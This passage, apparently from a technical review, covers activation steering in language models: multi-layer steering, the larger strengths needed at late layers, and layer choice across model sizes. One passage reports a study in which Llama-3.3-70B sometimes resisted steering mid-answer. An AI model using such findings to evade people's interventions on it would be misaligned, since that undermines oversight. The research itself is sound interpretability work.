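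Steering several layers at once is another way to avoid relying on a single layer. Wang and colleagues' joy vector had an effect of 0.55 when they added it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22, compared with 0.15 at layer 18 alone. The total amount added was also larger, so this doesn't prove that spreading the same amount over several layers is better. For sadness, half of the 12 layer pairs they tried did worse than the best single layer.

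Steering can require much more strength near the output. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of simpler components. For each feature, they looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, 12% of features at layer 20 and 27% at layer 22 did not reach this target at any strength they tried. In Gemma-2-9B, the share rose from 3% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, strong steering made the text incoherent so often that they left the layer out of their main analysis.

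Khan and colleagues used the same steering strengths at every layer, without scaling them to the activations, which could partly explain why the drawbacks of steering grew at later layers. Each layer also had its own set of features. Still, a team that has to steer at a late layer should expect to need higher strengths, and should check the quality of whole answers as it raises them.

Testing whole answers also matters because a test of only the first word would miss a model recovering from steering partway through. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovered mid-answer, with a phrase like "wait, that's not right", while the steering was still on. It recovered successfully in 3.8% of its answers, compared with under 1% for four smaller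 models.

### Other model sizes and checkpoints

There is much less evidence for steering than for reading on whether the best layer stays at the same relative depth as models grow. McKenzie and colleagues steered five models at relative depths between 0.41 and 0.62, but didn't run a full sweep to find the best layer in each. In Llama-3.3-70B, they got better results at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50, even though the features came from layer 50. This is another reason not to assume that a vector works best at the layer it came from.

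Billa compared five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Of 23 concepts, the number with a peak lens score above 0.1 rose from 5 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest. The average steering effect rose from 0.011 to 0.037, but it was already 0.038 in the 410-million-parameter model, so it didn't grow steadily with size. These results describe how well steering works at its best layer and don't show whether that layer changes with model size.

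Khan and colleagues' comparison of two Gemma models can't settle the question either, because size and relative depth changed together. At layer 20, far fewer features missed the target in the 9B model than in the 2B model, but that layer is at a relative depth of 0.48 in the 9B model and 0.77 in the 2B model.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering results across checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B have a similar problem, because the steering layer changed along with the amount of training. A new steering sweep after a model update should therefore include every layer, with a random vector at each for comparison. If the best layer barely beats the random vector, the vector or the concept is more likely to be the problem than the choice of layer.
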